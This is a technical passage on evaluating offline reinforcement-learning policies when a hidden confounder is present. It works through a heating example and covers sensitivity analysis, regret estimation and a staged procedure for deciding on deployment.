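The notation $do(\text{warm})$ means that the policy sets the water to warm regardless of the ovens. A model fitted to the log predicts cool rooms on 90% of warm-water afternoons, and held-out afternoons match this prediction. With 5,000 such afternoons from identical buildings, the 95% interval for the average return is about 109 to 111. The policy's actual average return is 90, which is lower than the return from setting the water to cold.

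Posterior predictive checks would show nothing wrong either, because the log looks exactly like one from a building without ovens, where operators choose at random and warm water works 90% of the time. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call the uncertainty between such possibilities "delphic". Unlike epistemic uncertainty, it remains even with infinite data of the same kind. They estimate it by training several models with different assumptions about the hidden factor, and penalise actions whose values differ between the models, so the penalty can reflect only the possibilities those models include.

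The error can grow with the number of decisions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) construct pairs of environments that produce identical logs, but the same policy's returns in the two differ by $2\varepsilon H$ over $H$ steps. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 steps, that is 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Importance sampling can do even worse, as Namkoong and colleagues show that its bias can grow exponentially. If a hidden factor makes each probability ratio 10% too high, the product after 50 decisions is about 117 times its correct value. A hidden factor that persists over time can also ruin an estimate even if it doesn't affect the logged actions, because the recorded state then leaves out something that affects later states.

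A sensitivity analysis can show how much confounding it would take to change the decision. Kausik and colleagues use a number $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the hidden variable raises or lowers the odds of a logged action. The operators used warm water on half of all afternoons, so the odds are 1 overall, 9 without the ovens and 1/9 with them. The true value of $\Gamma$ is therefore 9. Their formula gives these ranges for the return of always using warm water:

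| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Lowest return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 105 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 113.3 |
| 9 | 70 | 114.4 |

We can be sure that warm water is at least as good as cold only if $\Gamma$ is at most 3. The log does not contain $\Gamma$, but the owner can ask the operators whether anything unrecorded would have changed their choices that much. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends distrusting an estimate with a wide range until further data resolve the confounding.

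A record of the ovens would be the simplest such data. Liao and colleagues also use instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only by changing the action. The shift rota could serve as one if some operators prefer warm water and the rota is unrelated to the ovens. A small experiment would be more direct. If the owner used warm water on 30 randomly chosen afternoons and accepted it only if the rooms were cool on at least 25 of them, the probability of a wrong conclusion would be about 7% if warm water works 90% of the time, and 8% if it works 70% of the time.

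### A credible optimum for regret

Estimating regret also requires estimating the best achievable return. If the search in each sampled environment finds a policy worse than the best one, the estimated regret will be too small. Suppose the deployed policy earns 112 and the best possible return is 120, but the search finds a policy that earns only 95% of that, or 114. The estimated regret is then 2 instead of 8.

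A more basic problem is that gaps in the log can leave a policy's regret unknown even when its return is known exactly. Wang and colleagues extend their result by adding a first choice between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, which is worth either 0 or 1. Taking the fixed reward has a regret of 0 if the hard problem is worth 0 and 0.5 if it is worth 1, and no algorithm can determine which without an enormous log.

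The limit on regret that Fellows and colleagues derive from the PIL doesn't require estimating the optimum, but it is loose. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a PIL of 0.001 still allows regret of up to 62 out of a possible 100. Xiong and colleagues report that estimated regret followed a similar trend to true regret as the log grew. That trend can help a developer decide whether to collect more data, but it doesn't establish how much regret remains.

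Physical limits can provide a safer upper bound. If no plant of this type could earn more than 130, a policy that earns 112 has a regret of at most 18. For many decisions, a policy's improvement over the current operators is more useful than its regret, because the log records the operators' return directly.

### A procedure for the deployment decision

The evidence supports individual steps of the procedure below, but their order is inferred. If a step fails, the owner should keep the current policy until new data or a better model resolves the problem.

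1. Set the minimum acceptable return, any outcomes that are unacceptable at any frequency, and the length of run that matters. Calculate the operators' own return from the log. Inferred.
2. Ask the operators what they knew that the log leaves out, and calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to reverse the decision. The calculation is tested in simulated problems, the interview is inferred.
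3. Divide the log into separate parts for choosing the policy, estimating its return and calibrating the spread. Keep episodes whole and put the most recent ones in the test data. Inferred from the theory of selection bias.
4. Run the models through complete held-out episodes, and compare simulated logs with the real one, including the operators' return. The need for long test runs is tested on one robot. The rest is inferred.
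5. Repeat the whole process on logs simulated in known environments, and count how often the stated range contains the true return. Inferred for neural ensembles.
6. Rescale the ensemble's spread on the calibration data. Tested on one robot, where it corrected the middle of the distribution but not the tails.
7. Simulate the chosen policy, find where it leaves the logged conditions, and repeat the forecast with other reasonable priors for those conditions. If the decision changes, restrict the policy or collect data there. Inferred.
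8. Compare the low end of the forecast with the minimum from step 1. If the behaviour probabilities are available and runs are short, also calculate the capped importance-sampling bound. That bound is proved. Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL's range of predicted returns in five simulated environments with broad data, but using its low end as a threshold is inferred.
9. Start with a limited deployment and a fallback policy, and compare every prediction with what happens next. Return to the fallback if the errors exceed those on held-out data. The use of prediction errors as a warning is tested in one simulated task, and the threshold is inferred.
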